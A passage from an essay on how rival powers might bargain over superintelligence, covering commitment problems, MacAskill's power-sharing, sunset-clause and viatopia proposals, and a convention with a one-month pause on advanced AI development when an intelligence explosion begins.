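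The payments add up to 224, as much as B could expect from fighting in the first year. In every later year, the remaining payments are also worth exactly as much as fighting. A never has to promise more than B could still force it to pay, so the deal doesn't depend on trust. Slowing the growth of a rival's advantage can therefore prevent a war even if that rival ends up just as strong.

Some disputes are over a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site or control of the only superintelligence. Powell (2006) argued that the obstacle to settling them is also a commitment problem. The rivals could draw lots and avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser might then fight anyway. The coin toss in the rival-futures game had the same weakness.

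In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the Americans credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that the Americans should like the deal too, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it.

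Those two options are worth the same on average, so his argument works only if the last slices of the pie matter less than the first. That is plausible for a government that wants prosperity and security, but less so for one that wants to be ahead of everyone else, because sharing would give up some of the lead it was racing for. China would also need a guarantee that still held once the United States had superintelligence and could keep the whole pie.

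MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence could eventually enforce contracts that nobody can break. Rivals would first have to get through the period when only one of them might have superintelligence, and they would also have to trust whoever built the enforcement system. Until then, a rival that gives up power in exchange for something is safest if it receives that thing beforehand or could still force the other side to provide it.

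### Putting off the permanent choice

Rivals who cannot agree on a permanent arrangement may accept a temporary one. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. After five years its members started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

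MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions for AI expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. MacAskill suggests 20 years as one possible term, but says lawmakers could instead measure the term by how much computation AI systems had done. If AI did decades' worth of thinking in a single year, a 20-year law might be badly out of date long before it expired.

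An expiry date protects a weaker party only if that party can still refuse to renew the agreement when the date arrives. If A has become dominant by then, B will negotiate from a worse position than at the start. The parties also have to decide what happens if they fail to renew. If A's rules continue, A has no reason to negotiate. If all limits disappear, the party that most wants to race has no reason to renew them.

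Governments could also restrict the choices that would be hardest to undo. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could outgrow every other country without attacking any of them, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth. Forethought suggests rules that would take effect only when needed, for example when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the earth's. Another possible rule would require international agreement before anyone claimed resources outside the solar system.

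Such rules may be easier to negotiate now than later, since no country can use those resources yet or knows which country will be able to use them first. But MacAskill admits that the relevant governments do not discuss the subject seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely for decades. By the time they consider it urgent, some of them may have a great deal to lose from an agreement.

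### Planning a stopover

Postponing the choice of a future could avoid a quarrel and, more importantly, give humanity time to choose well. Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue for a "long reflection", a period when humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good future would be before committing to one. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) broadens this idea into "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version of viatopia.

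A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill thinks societies can likewise identify conditions useful for almost any aim, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help people choose well, including open options and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

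MacAskill presents this as an alternative to both utopian planning and Popper's advice to deal with evils one at a time. He agrees with Popper that utopian planners are usually wrong about what an ideal society would be. But he thinks superintelligence would bring many problems at once, and that people who dealt with them one by one would have no way to decide which mattered most. For instance, they might speed up AI to cure diseases without considering what they would lose by having less time to prepare.

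Viatopia still requires people to agree on some controversial things. People who are sure they know how everyone should live have little reason to keep other options open. Richard Sutton might object if keeping them open meant central control of AI, and the Sanders bill would permanently close the option of building superintelligence. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but institutions that nobody can overturn are a form of lock-in. His list is provisional, and he has not yet said how to balance stability against openness.

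### A convention when AI begins to accelerate

MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to create some of this time. His plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, concerns an "intelligence explosion", when AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, so much that governments might have only months or a few years to make many enormous decisions.

The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once the explosion began. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to help decide when it had begun. Other countries could send delegates to the convention if they also paused and let others verify that they had. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and resources in space. They would also consider what rights digital minds should have and how democracy could survive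 once machines could replace soldiers and police.

The timing is meant to address the commitment problem. MacAskill wants the convention to meet before any country is far more powerful than the rest, while others can still withhold essential equipment or make other serious threats. He also wants it late enough for leaders to see what is coming and use AI to help them negotiate. Politicians and campaigners would find it easier to prepare for a single date than for a gradual acceleration.

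A month is very little time, given that the cloning talks lasted more than three years without producing a treaty. MacAskill expects negotiators to do much of the work beforehand, as often happens before a constitutional convention, and says they could extend the pause. But nothing would stop a government from saving its largest demands for the final week.

The treaties would also have to last after the convention ended, when the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the Americans might keep their promises anyway, or that the treaties could require an international project to carry out any further development. The first reply relies on goodwill, but an international project would make the promises more credible if it was running before the United States pulled ahead. MacAskill expects the Americans to make most of the final decisions, so the plan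 might be more acceptable in Washington than in Beijing. Even so, the Trump administration would have to drop its opposition to global governance of AI.

### Who gains from waiting?

Any pause would affect some groups more than others. If it covers only the most advanced systems, competitors can keep working until they reach the same level. A one-month pause would then reduce a 12-month lead to 11 months, but it would halve a two-month lead. If everyone has to stop, those behind can't use the pause to catch up. Patients waiting for a cure may lose the most, whichever companies or countries are ahead.

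Someone also has to enforce the delay. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that laws to slow software progress would be hard to enforce, and that each country might be tempted to speed up in secret. He is more hopeful about limits on new power stations and chips, because other countries can see factories and construction sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also be easier to enforce on chips than on research.

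An enforcer strong enough to stop every other project could make the choice that the delay was meant to postpone. Forethought warns that a country or project in control of superintelligence might grow into something like a world government. MacAskill therefore prefers plans that divide power among several companies or countries. Giving more members a say would make it harder for one of them to take over, but they would also have more trouble agreeing on when to end the delay.

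Reflection may not bring agreement either, since people's values can grow further apart as they think. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many people may not want to follow their own reflection wherever it leads. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may use superintelligent advisers in the same way. Rivals who still disagreed after a long reflection would then have to find a compromise. The delay would have been worthwhile if they understood the choices better by then and could still bargain as equals.

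### What each approach needs

| Approach | What the parties must verify | Balance of power | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a rule | Whether each party follows it | Must last, unless the parties would keep the rule even if they were dominant | That others understand the rule in the same way |
| Trade or divide | Whether each party delivers its side and causes no harm across the border | Must last until the parties have made all their payments, and longer if they divide territory | That nobody invented a threat to get paid |
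| Postpone the choice | Whether anyone is secretly moving ahead | Must last until the parties make the choice | That those who gain from waiting will let it end |

A narrow rule generally requires the least from the parties. If it covers accidents that each country already wants to prevent, it may need little inspection and can survive a change in power. Trade can settle larger disputes, but the parties must know more about one another's values and intentions. Postponement requires the most verification when it involves stopping AI development, because a single secret project could determine the outcome for everyone. It requires much less when it only means putting an expiry date on an agreement.

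Rivals can also combine these approaches. Suppose A's rules would last 20 years, over which A would gain 2 points and B would lose 1, both at a steady rate. Under a five-year agreement, A would gain 0.5 and B would lose only 0.25, so A could persuade B to join by giving it slightly more than 0.25 and still benefit. The two would then negotiate again. B should accept only if it expects that it will still be able to refuse then, and a country whose rival might have superintelligence within five years would be unwise to count on that.
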